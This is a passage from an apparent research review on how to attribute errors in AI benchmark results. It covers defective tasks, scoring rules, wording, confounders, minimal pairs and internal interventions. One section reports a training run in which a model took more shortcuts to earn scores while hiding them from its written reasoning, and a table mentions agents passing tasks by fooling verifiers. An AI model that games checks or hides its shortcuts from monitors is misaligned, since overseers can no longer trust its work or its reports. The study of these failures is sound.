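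The review recommends measuring only the intended ability. This is difficult because even to answer a simple reasoning question, a model must follow instructions, know some facts and write the answer in the right form. About a fifth of the benchmarks require an output format that can itself be hard to produce. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such side skills separately and letting models retry after a formatting failure.

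Ignoring this advice harms error attribution more than accuracy. A formatting failure lowers the accuracy score however it is labeled, but if an evaluator labels it "faulty reasoning", an engineer will try to fix reasoning that works. A benchmark can also hide a weakness. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A model that makes no arithmetic slips on AIME may still make many with larger numbers.

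Experts may also disagree on how to define the ability behind a semantic failure mode. Coreference resolution, for example, is working out that "he" means Robert in "Robert woke up before he went to school". Porada (2025) found in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that the standard benchmarks for this ability use competing definitions and rank models differently. A response that counts as a wrong reference on one benchmark could therefore be correct on another.

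### Faulty tasks and strict scoring

If no model can solve a task, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to tell the two apart. Terminal-Bench tests agents on practical computer work, and a program called a verifier checks the result. In the production record of its third version, 125 of 639 scored tasks had no honest pass, meaning that no agent had passed them in an ordinary attempt. The researchers put each of the 125 through a series of checks and stopped at the first one that applied:

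| Check, in order | Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns account for at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| There is firm evidence that an agent can pass by fooling the verifier | Passable only by cheating | 4 |
| The reference solution passes every time it is run | Candidate for a truly hard task | 78 |
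| None of the above | Solvability unknown | 21 |

Two of the tasks illustrate that a score of zero doesn't show why an agent failed. On one, agents failed 33 times although the reference solution worked, and a typical failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). On the other, a server problem ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any substantial work, so an evaluator who labelled those failures "poor planning" would be wrong.

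The figure of 78 is an upper limit on what the evidence supports. For 53 of these tasks, the record contains only one run of the reference solution, so requiring at least two would leave 25. A working reference solution also doesn't show that agents failed at the part meant to be hard, because they may have spent most of their time installing software.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a method for building test tasks for agents, gives another reason for caution. Its first check, like Terminal-Bench's, requires that the reference solution pass and that doing nothing fail. This check rejected 349 candidates in 1,451 rounds of task building. A review of what the tasks required then rejected 638 that had passed the first check. In 255 rounds, the checking program enforced a requirement that the instructions never mentioned, and in 220 the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the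 task. These were drafts, so finished benchmarks should contain fewer defects. In a separate classification of 940 failures, *ProbeAgent* attributed 95.0% to the substance of the task, 3.1% to the software that runs the agent, and 1.9% to formatting.

Even a few defective items can account for most of a strong model's errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items are so defective that every model gets them wrong. They make up 15% of the errors of a model with 80% accuracy, 30% at 90% accuracy, and 60% at 95%. The share rises because stronger models make fewer other mistakes. At 95% accuracy, a breakdown of the model's errors would mostly describe defects in the benchmark.

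Something like this seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software issues. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks that models had repeatedly failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description that could cause correct solutions to fail. The defect rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because OpenAI selected tasks with many failures. But error attribution also starts from failures, so the higher figure is the relevant one for explaining why models fail.

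Ding and colleagues tried to avoid such defects in their own benchmark, where an agent must write an entire software project from a specification. A project has to pass every hidden test, so a single unfair test can turn a success into a failure. They therefore used language models to look for mismatches between specifications and tests, first by reading both and then by examining failed attempts, and then fixed the mismatches they found.

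They then audited 744 attempts, one by each of four models at each of the 186 tasks. In 29 of these, a judge model attributed at least one failed test to the task. Excluding those tests would turn 16 of the 29 attempts into successes. The other 13 would still fail because of the models' own errors.

Ding and colleagues report these results as 3.9% and 2.2% of all attempts, but for error attribution the denominator should be failed attempts. Judging from the four models' average scores, about 380 attempts failed, so the judge attributed roughly 8% of failures at least partly to the task and about 4% entirely to it.

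### Who decides that the task is at fault?

The judge in that audit, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models being examined. Ding and colleagues caution that it may have missed requirements that follow from several parts of a long specification, and so attributed real model errors to the task. It may also have attributed task defects to the models. The same kind of audit had already guided the repairs, so any type of defect that judge models tend to overlook could have survived both rounds.

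*World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthDCB, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated devices in a home, a car and a phone. GPT-6 Luna assigned causes to all 27,252 failed first attempts by 22 models, and attributed 399 of them to the task or its scoring. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed those 399 attributions and upheld 212.

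In one of the upheld cases, the agent had to say whether the cabin or the multimedia system had the lower volume. It found volumes of 20 and 60 and chose the cabin. The reference answer was an empty list, because the scoring program had looked for places with a lower volume than the cabin. The agent also made an error by submitting plain text instead of a list, so the second judge recorded both causes.

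The review could only lower the number of failures blamed on tasks, because nobody rechecked the other 26,853 failures. If 1% of those were due to defective tasks, that would add about 270 and more than double the number blamed on tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the judges with three people on 200 failures. They measured the overlap between two sets of labels, where 100% means identical sets. The people averaged 65% overlap with one another, and the two judges averaged 71% and 69% with the people. This is a good result for the judges in general, but they blamed the task for only about one failure in a hundred. An ordinary sample of 200 would contain only two or three such cases, which is too few to show much about whether the judges can recognise a defective task.

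In the Terminal-Bench study, a panel of judge models was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested attempts, but the majority verdict matched the human label on only 41. If both figures refer to the same 53 attempts, the panel unanimously contradicted the human label on at least seven.

### Answer format and length limits

An item can be free of errors and still have a scoring rule that hides what the model did. One type of question in SynthDCB asks an agent to list everything that meets a condition. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 85.5% of these questions and GPT-6 Astra on only 4.3%, although the two did about equally well on the benchmark as a whole.

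One question required the agent to check the noise level in the trunk of a car and then say which places had a different level. Astra found a level of 40 in the trunk, 30 in the cabin and 120 outside. It submitted "40" and then the correct list, the cabin and the exterior. The scoring program accepted only the list, so it marked the attempt as failed.

Of Astra's 132 failures on this type of question, 129 contained the correct list plus an extra answer of this kind. If the program had ignored the extra answer, Astra's success rate would have been about 98%. The judge nevertheless put nearly all of the failed first attempts under "task-wise coordination", part of a group of errors called "complex reasoning". Astra did misjudge how many answers to submit, which would matter in software that expects exactly one. But a reader who saw only the category would conclude that Astra has trouble finding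 the right places. Zhu and colleagues themselves attribute the low score to how Astra divided up the task and understood the answer rules.

Strict formats don't always distort the results. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on defeasible reasoning, where new information can overturn a conclusion. An answer counts as a success only if it is completely correct, so many nearly right responses fail. The researchers searched the 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks for correct answers in the wrong layout and found only 6. Of the failures, 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement. This check takes little effort and would have revealed the problem with Astra's score immediately.

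Length limits can cause a similar confusion. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on their reasoning tasks and tested it on other benchmarks. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 5.4 points, but the share of its answers that hit the length limit also fell, from 6.6% to 1.5%. On questions where neither version hit the limit, the gain was only 1.9 points and could have been due to chance. Someone who sorted the eliminated errors by subject might conclude that the model had become better at physics, when much of the gain came from finishing more of its answers.

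### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Unsolvable items, strict grading and length limits were all issues in a 2025 dispute about whether reasoning models can really reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave these models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15.

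Another puzzle was River Crossing. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models solved small puzzles but failed at larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began well, but beyond about eight disks they broke the rules, repeated positions or gave invalid sequences of moves. They also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard. The Apple researchers took this as evidence that the models' reasoning breaks down as problems become more complex.

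The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the researchers had included such puzzles and scored every response to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so the limit for k = 3 is five pairs. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have received the same zero as a model that sent the actors across illegally, so we can learn nothing about reasoning from these scores.

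In reply, the Apple researchers restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argued that the conclusion still held because most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also objected to grading that requires a long answer to be perfect. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all T tokens are right is:

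P(all correct) = pᵀ

If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of producing a perfect 10,000-token answer. At 99.9%, the chance is below 0.005%. A tiny error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in performance. But this calculation ignores the possibility that a model corrects its mistakes, and errors are often not independent. Deveci and colleagues tested for independence in their own benchmark by comparing the rate of completely correct answers with the rate that independent errors would produce. The actual rate was higher in 45 of 47 comparisons, because errors clustered in particular problems.

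Critics also suspected that models had run out of room to write their answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi, which is solvable at every size, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No response reached the limit, so running out of tokens did not cause the failures. Length may still have contributed. A complete list of moves for 15 disks would not fit into 30,000 tokens, and a model may stop early or give a summary because the full list would be too long, thus failing without reaching the limit.

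As further evidence, the Apple researchers gave the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed at about the same size. This suggests that discovering the method wasn't their main difficulty. It doesn't show that they were unable to carry it out, because the required answer was just as long as before. The result for Checker Jumping is more informative because that puzzle needs fewer moves. Models failed at it even earlier, and the algorithm didn't help there either.

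The dispute weakens the original claim but does not refute it. The results for six or more pairs in River Crossing are worthless, and a failure to write out thousands of moves is weak evidence about reasoning. But neither objection explains why the models of that time failed an 11-move puzzle or made illegal moves with nine disks. Illegal moves, refusals and unfinished lists all received the same score, and reading the responses would tell them apart.

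### Wording with two meanings

Suppose Ana must be at the office. Is it incorrect that she is probably there? The answer is no. Taken literally, "Is it not correct that she is probably there?" means the same thing and has the same answer. But many English speakers would hear it as a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that she's probably there?", and say yes.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on pairs of questions like this. On average, the models answered 52.3% correctly when a prefix expressed the negation ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% when the question used the word "not". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the second form is ambiguous and describe the choice between the two forms as a confounder in benchmark design.

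The ambiguity could explain most of the gap for some models. Since the questions have yes-or-no answers, we can rescore the "not" questions as requests for agreement, which reverses the marking of every answer. The table shows the rescored results for the four models with the largest gaps.

| Model | With a prefix | With "not", read literally | With "not", read as a request for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
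| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

On the second reading, the first three models do at least as well with "not" as with a prefix. They seem to have reasoned about probability the same way in both cases. Gemma 4 31B's answers fit neither reading well, and it may have switched between them.

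However, a model that overlooked the word "not" would give the same answers as one that took the question as a request for agreement. Losing a negation is a semantic failure mode, but many people would read the question as the second model did. As with skills that always occur together, scoring the answers cannot separate the two cases. The models' written reasoning might, but Hasan and colleagues switched it off wherever they could to test direct answers.

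Neither explanation fits all the results. The models also did badly on questions that began "Does it not follow that", answering 29.2% correctly, but they answered 56.5% correctly when the question began "Is it not probable that". A model that overlooks "not" should do badly on both, and so should one that treats every such question as a request for agreement.

The same study shows how a habit of saying yes can pass for a logical error. Some of its questions invite a fallacy, such as concluding that something is probable because it is possible. On the questions without negation, Qwen3 0.6B rejected such invalid conclusions only 3.0% of the time, which looks like a severe weakness in logic. But it accepted valid conclusions 99.7% of the time, because it said yes to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate a "competence floor":

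floor = min(accuracy when the answer is yes, accuracy when the answer is no)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Before labeling fallacies, an evaluator should check whether the model ever answers no.

Wording can also leave out information that the scoring program requires. SynthDCB includes versions of its tasks in eight styles. In the plainest style, one instruction is to set a bedroom lamp to 20% brightness. In the vaguest, it is "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer." The target is 20% in both versions, so an agent that responds to the vague instruction by dimming the lamp to 30% has done what the user asked but still fails. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 36 points lower with the vague instructions than with the plain ones. Some of that drop may reflect poor judgement about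 what users want, but some of it is unavoidable for any agent because the vague instructions omit details needed to pass.

### Categories that differ in difficulty

A model may make more errors in one category because its items are harder for a reason unrelated to the category itself. Suppose a model fails 25% of long questions and 5% of short ones, and negation has no effect on its accuracy. If 80% of the questions with a negation are long, but only 20% of the others are, the model will fail 21% of the questions with a negation (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5%) and 9% of the others. An evaluator would probably report a serious problem with negation. The error labels could support this diagnosis, because a judge that finds a negation in a failed question could easily name it as the cause.

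The levels in *ArgGYM* are a real example of a category that stands for something else. The 1,440 problems are divided into 15 levels, and models do much worse at the higher ones. From the first five levels to the last five, GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 45.2% to 16.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 88.1% to 76.5%. But the levels differ in many ways at once, including the length of the chains of inference and the number of conflicting arguments, so these drops don't establish that models fail because the problems are advanced.

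Deveci and colleagues therefore ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant. Once they accounted for the problems' structure, level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. In one task, models had to decide whether each of several claims was justified, overruled or undecided. Errors in this task were associated with long derivations and with claims whose correct status was "undecided", but not with the number of claims.

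This is a more useful diagnosis than "fails at high levels", because a developer can write training problems with long derivations or undecided claims. It is still only an association. The levels were designed to differ in structure, so level may vary little once structure is held constant, and the analysis could miss a small effect of level. Long derivations may also correlate with a feature the analysis left out.

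The benchmark also tests two rules for deciding which of two conflicting arguments is stronger, and lower accuracy on one rule's problems may not mean that a model has trouble with the rule itself. The last-link rule compares only the final uncertain steps of the arguments, while the weakest-link rule considers the uncertain parts of the whole argument. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones, but the researchers generated the two sets independently, so the problems may differ in other ways. In one task, for example, every weakest-link problem requires the model to rank two premises, and hardly any model ever solves these problems.

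To separate the effect of the rule from that of the problems, Deveci and colleagues retested Qwen3.5-4B on some of the same problems with the rule switched. On 60 weakest-link problems, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% under the last-link rule. On 60 last-link problems, it fell from 23.3% to 20.0% under the weakest-link rule, a difference well within the range of chance. The rule itself probably causes some of the difficulty, at least for this model and this task. Comparing the two original sets could not have shown this, however a judge had labeled the errors.

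## What evidence shows that a failure mode caused an error?

Deveci and colleagues changed the rule but kept the problem, which is a more direct test of a suspected cause than any label. The table lists five kinds of evidence for a claim such as "the phrase 'all but' caused this error," from weakest to strongest, using model A's answer of "12" to the bakery question as the example.

| Evidence | In the bakery example | What it supports |
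|---|---|---|
| Preserved record | The question, the settings and the full response ending in "12" | The model gave this answer under these conditions |
| Quoted passage | "so the bakery sold 12 loaves" | The transcript contains this mistake |
| Association across items | The model fails more often on questions with "all but" than on other questions | The phrase predicts errors, perhaps because of something that tends to accompany it |
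| Controlled comparison | The model fails more often when a question says "all but" than when the same question says "left over" | The wording causes some errors, though not necessarily this one |
| Intervention that removes the error | Changing the wording, or a value inside the model, turns this "12" into "28" | The change is enough to prevent this error |

The order is only a rough guide. A large controlled comparison is stronger evidence than an unrepeated intervention on a single answer, and even a successful intervention may not show what caused the original error.

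### What the record must preserve

The April 2026 *Position* paper on item-level data, which also presents the OpenEval archive, compares a lone benchmark score to an exam average published without the candidates' answers. It argues that the questions people most want to ask about a score are about individual items. Average accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, rose for years, but the average can't show whether the models knew more, the items had become too easy, or the models had seen the items in training. Item-level data also exposes suspicious items. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, the reference answer may be wrong.

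*Position* wants evaluators to keep the test conditions, the text of each item, each response and the score of each response. That is enough to look for associations, but someone who wants to check an attribution needs more:

- the item's exact text, with any attached files, its reference answer and its scoring rule
- the model version, settings, instructions, tools and length limit
- the full transcript, and whether its reasoning is complete or only a summary
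- the score and whatever the scoring program reported
- the label, its definition at the time, who or what assigned it, the instructions they followed, and any other labels that also fit
- the passage behind the label and its place in the transcript
- for a comparison or an intervention, the altered version and every response to it, including those that didn't change
- the failures that the evaluator left out, and why

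Evaluators are most likely to omit the last two, because a paper reads better with only the successful tests. Without those two, a reader can't tell whether a method explained most failures or only the convenient ones.

### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

Judge models usually support a label by quoting the response. The quotation proves that the response contains those words, but not that they led to the answer. A language model's written reasoning is itself an output, and it may omit parts of the internal calculation that produced the answer or give a justification that played no role in it.

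Training can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

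*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If that figure reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46. A judge that must quote a mention of a shortcut before assigning a label would have reported a fall from 89 to 80, even though the total had risen.

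Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Misreadings may behave differently from shortcuts, since hiding a misreading doesn't help a model avoid a penalty. At the end of the run, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning. A quote from the reasoning that shows a mistake is therefore useful evidence that the mistake happened, but the lack of such a quote is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Outsiders also rarely know what pressures a developer put on the reasoning during training. Researchers can test a passage by editing it and letting the model continue from there, as they do with long agent tasks.

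### Crossed designs and minimal pairs

An association doesn't depend on what the model wrote about itself, but it is vulnerable to confounders, such as questions with a negation also being longer. A crossed design deals with this by testing every combination of the suspected causes. Suppose an evaluator writes short and long questions, half of them with a negation, and a model achieves these invented accuracies:

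| | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 82% |
| Long | 68% | 60% |

Of the 30-point gap between the short plain questions and the long negated ones, negation accounts for 8 points and length for the other 22. The effect of negation is 8 points at either length. Someone who compared only these two groups might attribute the whole gap to negation.

The two effects add up in this example, but they may not in others. If the model had scored 45% on the long negated questions, negation would have lowered accuracy by 8 points on short questions and 23 on long ones, and a single figure for the effect of negation would not describe either drop.

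The table also shows that negation can explain only some of the errors. The model fails 18% of the short negated questions and 10% of the short plain ones. Negation therefore accounts for a net 8 of every 18 errors on short negated questions (44%), and 8 of every 40 on long ones (20%). A judge model that labelled every failed negated question "lost negation" would probably be wrong about most of them, however well its quotations matched.

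An evaluator can find out which errors are among the 8 by using minimal pairs, which are questions that differ only in the suspected cause. Suppose the model answers 100 short questions, each in a plain and a negated version. It gets 81 right in both versions, 9 only in the plain version, 1 only in the negated version, and 9 in neither. Its accuracy is again 90% on the plain versions and 82% on the negated ones.

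If these were two unrelated sets of 100 questions, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 10% of the time. With pairs, only the ten questions whose result changed matter. They split nine to one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The pairs also separate the nine questions where negation probably made the difference from the nine that the model fails with or without it.

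Writing a good pair takes care because inserting "not" into a question usually changes the correct answer, and the new answer may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to the negation. The bakery question avoids this problem because "sold all but 12" and "sold some and had 12 left over" both give the answer 28.

### Holding knowledge fixed

Pairs are harder to build when the suspected cause isn't a word. A model may fail a question about tax law because it doesn't know the relevant rule, or because it knows the rule but applies it badly. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two causes.

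They started with 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three Korean benchmarks, and had GPT-5.4 rate how much application each one requires:

- A0: the fact or rule is itself the answer.
- A1: the question states how the rule fits the case.
- A2: one rule applies, but the reader must judge whether the case meets its condition.
- A3: two or more rules compete, and the reader must decide which one governs the case.

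Three Korean models answered 88.5% of the A1 questions correctly but only 60.0% of the A3 questions. This association is badly confounded, because the share of questions that need specialist knowledge also rose, from 40.3% at A1 to 77.3% at A3, and nearly three quarters of the A3 questions came from a single benchmark of professional licensing exams.

Kim and colleagues therefore wrote new questions that require the same knowledge as existing ones but more application of it. For each source question, GPT-5.5 first listed the facts and rules required, how they relate to one another, and what lies outside the list. It then wrote harder questions using only that list. With the list, 1.9% of the generated questions required additional knowledge, compared with 20.4% when the model was only instructed to stick to the original knowledge. Automated checks and human annotators reduced 1,964 candidates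 to 287 questions.

Thirty A1 source questions had new versions at both A2 and A3. On these matched sets, none of the eight models Kim and colleagues tested did better at A3 than at A2. The Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7%, while GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 93.3%. GPT-5.4 labelled the three Korean models' errors and attributed 76.9% of those at A3 to misapplied knowledge, compared with 60.0% at A2 and 37.3% at A1.

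Combining those shares with the models' accuracies shows that application failures did become more common, rising from about 33% of all answers at A2 to about 55% at A3.

The step from A1 to A2 is less informative because Kim and colleagues selected questions based on whether models failed them. They chose source questions that at least two of the three Korean models had failed, and kept a new question only if a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, failed it. The A2 and A3 questions both passed the second filter, so they are easier to compare with each other than with their source questions.

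The labels also don't match the design well. If the required knowledge stays the same, a model that lacks a fact at A1 should still lack it at A3. Yet knowledge failures fell from at least 28% of the three models' answers at A1 to about 10% at A3. The judge may find more misapplication in complicated cases, or the harder questions may use only some of the listed facts. Either way, the change in accuracy is better evidence than the change in labels.

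Kim and colleagues then gave the models three facts from the list along with each question. At A2, this raised accuracy to between 83.3% and 100% for every model except Aya Expanse 32B. At A3, accuracy reached only 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts relate, such as which rule is the exception, raised accuracy at A3 by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points.

If a model still makes an error when given the relevant facts, a lack of those facts isn't the cause. Correcting an error by supplying the facts is weaker evidence that the model lacked them, because it may have already learned them and needed help selecting them from the hundreds of other rules it has learned.

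### Same task, different framing

A controlled comparison can show what triggers a failure without showing its cause. Suppose a model completes 60% of 200 coding tasks when they are described as work for a hospital, but 45% of the same tasks when they are described as work for a casino.

The tasks match, so the casino versions are not simply harder. A judge that saw only the failed casino tasks could easily blame poor coding, but the comparison shows that poor coding does not adequately explain the failures.

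The gap does not show how the framing lowers performance. Training might have left the model reluctant to help with gambling, or the mention of a casino might lead it to add features that nobody requested, and either would produce the same gap.

### Strengthening the response to "not"

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can look there for the cause of an error. A language model processes text in layers. Within these layers, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons raise or lower the odds of particular answers. Researchers can test what each part contributes by changing some of its values while the model runs.

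In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 105,048 minimal pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these repetitions may be attempts to be helpful, since people rarely ask negated questions like this one. Yoon and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, but an unambiguous question can still look like a typing error.

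They examined Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, in most detail. When it handles a negation correctly, some attention heads take less information from "Spain", others strengthen the signal that the answer should be a city, and certain neurons promote a default alternative such as Paris. To check that these parts matter, the researchers set five heads and 256 neurons to the values they have when the question contains no "not". The model returned to its original answer in 56.3% of the cases it had previously handled correctly.

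In the failures, the same changes occur but are weaker. One head normally gives 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain", but only 8.6% when the model handles the negation correctly. In failures, the figure drops from 38.1% only to 17.2%.

Yoon and colleagues therefore strengthened the response to negation in cases where a model had repeated its answer. They blocked selected attention heads from taking information from words like "Spain" and doubled the change in 256 neurons. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen components.

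| Model | Failures tested | Answer changed | Answer changed with random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 604 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 606 | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 473 | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 527 | 45.7% | 2.0% |

The control makes this strong evidence that the selected parts can influence the error. But more than half of the failures remained in every model. The percentages also count any changed answer, whether or not the new answer was suitable. In Gemma 3 12B, nearly all of the effect came from the neurons, as changing the heads alone altered only 5.1% of the answers.

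### Tracing one wrong token

Most benchmark failures don't come with a matching question that the model answers correctly. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such failures one at a time. They located the first token at which a response goes wrong and looked for a replacement that would lead the model to a correct response. They then calculated how much each input token had pushed the model towards the wrong token rather than the replacement.

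In one case, a user asked for an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma, where "and" would have been fine. The calculation shows that the word "commas" in the instructions did little to discourage the comma in this model, but clearly discouraged it in the larger Qwen3-4B. An evaluator who labels this error "dropped a stated condition" has evidence from inside the model that the condition had too little effect.

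The method depends on finding a single token that would have made the response succeed, and most failures don't have one. Only 17.0% of failures were usable on GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, compared with 19.6% for coding, 20.8% for following instructions and 40.7% for mathematics.

Tan and colleagues break down 57 usable failures from the last three benchmarks. The weights of the input tokens explained 34 of them. The other 23 required a map of how influence travels through the layers, which explained some but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. In one of these errors, Qwen3-0.6B correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote the next digit as 0 instead of 1, a mistake that can't be traced to any word in the question. If a fifth of failures are usable and input tokens explain three fifths of those, the input-token weights explain about one failure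 in eight.

People also have to interpret the results, so calculations inside a model don't remove the problem of rater agreement. Two annotators agreed on the pattern behind a failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. Afterwards they agreed on 83% of 24 coding failures. The calculations came from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

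### Why a repair is not a diagnosis

Tan and colleagues had much more success at removing errors than at explaining them. They took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the most influential input tokens, one after another, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time, after an average of 1.7 tokens, even on mathematics, where the same method often produced no explanation.

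A cruder way of ranking the tokens did almost as well. In the itinerary example, it gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" and largely missed the ban on commas. Masking its highest-ranked tokens, 3.7 on average, still removed 96.7% of the errors. Deleting the number 12 from the bakery question would likewise stop a model from answering "12", but the presence of the number isn't the failure mode.

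Strengthening a part of the model raises a similar problem. Suppose a model repeats "Madrid" whenever its support for that answer exceeds the suppression that "not" produces. On one question the support is 6 and the suppression is 4, so the model fails. Doubling the suppression to 8 fixes the error, but this doesn't show which of the two was abnormal. The same fix would work whether the support was unusually strong (normally 3, say) or the suppression was unusually weak (normally 7).

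Yoon and colleagues tested whether unusually strong support for the original answer caused the failures. They measured how much the information from words like "Spain" contributes to that answer when the question has no negation. If stronger support were the cause, this contribution should be larger in the failed cases. It was not detectably larger in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B it was smaller. They therefore distinguish being able to change a failed answer from explaining what caused the failure. The weaker drop in attention suggests insufficient suppression, but it is only associated with failure.

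In one of their training experiments, fine-tuning fixed only part of the problem. After training on examples of acceptable alternatives, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 96.8% of negated questions of the kind it had trained on, up from 58.1%. But it had mostly learned a few stock replies, and a measure of the variety of its answers fell from 90.9% to 8.0%. When the most common reply was the answer that the question excluded, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

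Disabling parts of a model can mislead in the same way. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling 25 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by an average of 37.3 points. The model evidently needs those heads, but its everyday errors may still occur when all 25 are working normally.

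In a more convincing test, researchers would raise the suspected part in failed cases to the level typical of successes, which is more realistic than doubling it, and lower it in successful cases to the level typical of failures. If the first change removes errors, the second creates them, and random changes of the same size do neither, the part very probably contributes to the failures.

Evaluators without access to a model's internal values can do something similar by changing the wording of a question. In one version of the bakery question, they can replace "all but 12" with "12 left over", and in another, reword only the sentence about baking. Each version needs many runs, because if a model answers correctly 40% of the time, a change with no effect will appear to fix the error in 40% of single runs. If only replacing "all but" reliably changes the answer from 12 to 28, and the same replacement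 also corrects answers to other questions that contain the phrase, the evaluator has good reason to call the phrase a cause of the error.

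## At which step did a long task go wrong?

Rewording a question and asking it again takes little effort when the whole task is one question, but an agent that searches the web, fills in forms or edits code may take hundreds of steps and could go wrong at any of them. Some mistakes do no harm, and the agent corrects others. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later.

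### First error, decisive error and visible failure

Suppose an agent has to bring a bakery's stock back up to 40 sacks of flour for at most €600. Its run looks like this:

| Step | What the agent does | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the stock sheet, which lists 12 sacks | |
| 2 | Notes that 21 sacks are left | First error |
| 3 | Rereads the sheet, corrects the figure to 12 and works out that it needs 28 more | |
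| 4 | Opens last year's price list instead of this year's | Decisive error |
| 5 | Chooses supplier A at €20 a sack over supplier B at €21 | |
| 6 | Orders 28 sacks from A | |
| 7 | Receives an invoice for €700, because A now charges €25 | Visible failure |

The decisive error is the one whose correction would have changed the outcome. Here it was step 4, where the agent used an outdated list. With this year's list, it would have seen that B still charges €21 and would have paid €588. An evaluator who labels the first error, which did no harm, will report that the agent misreads numbers, and one who labels the visible failure will report that it overspends. An engineer needs the label for step 4, "used outdated information", to know what to fix.

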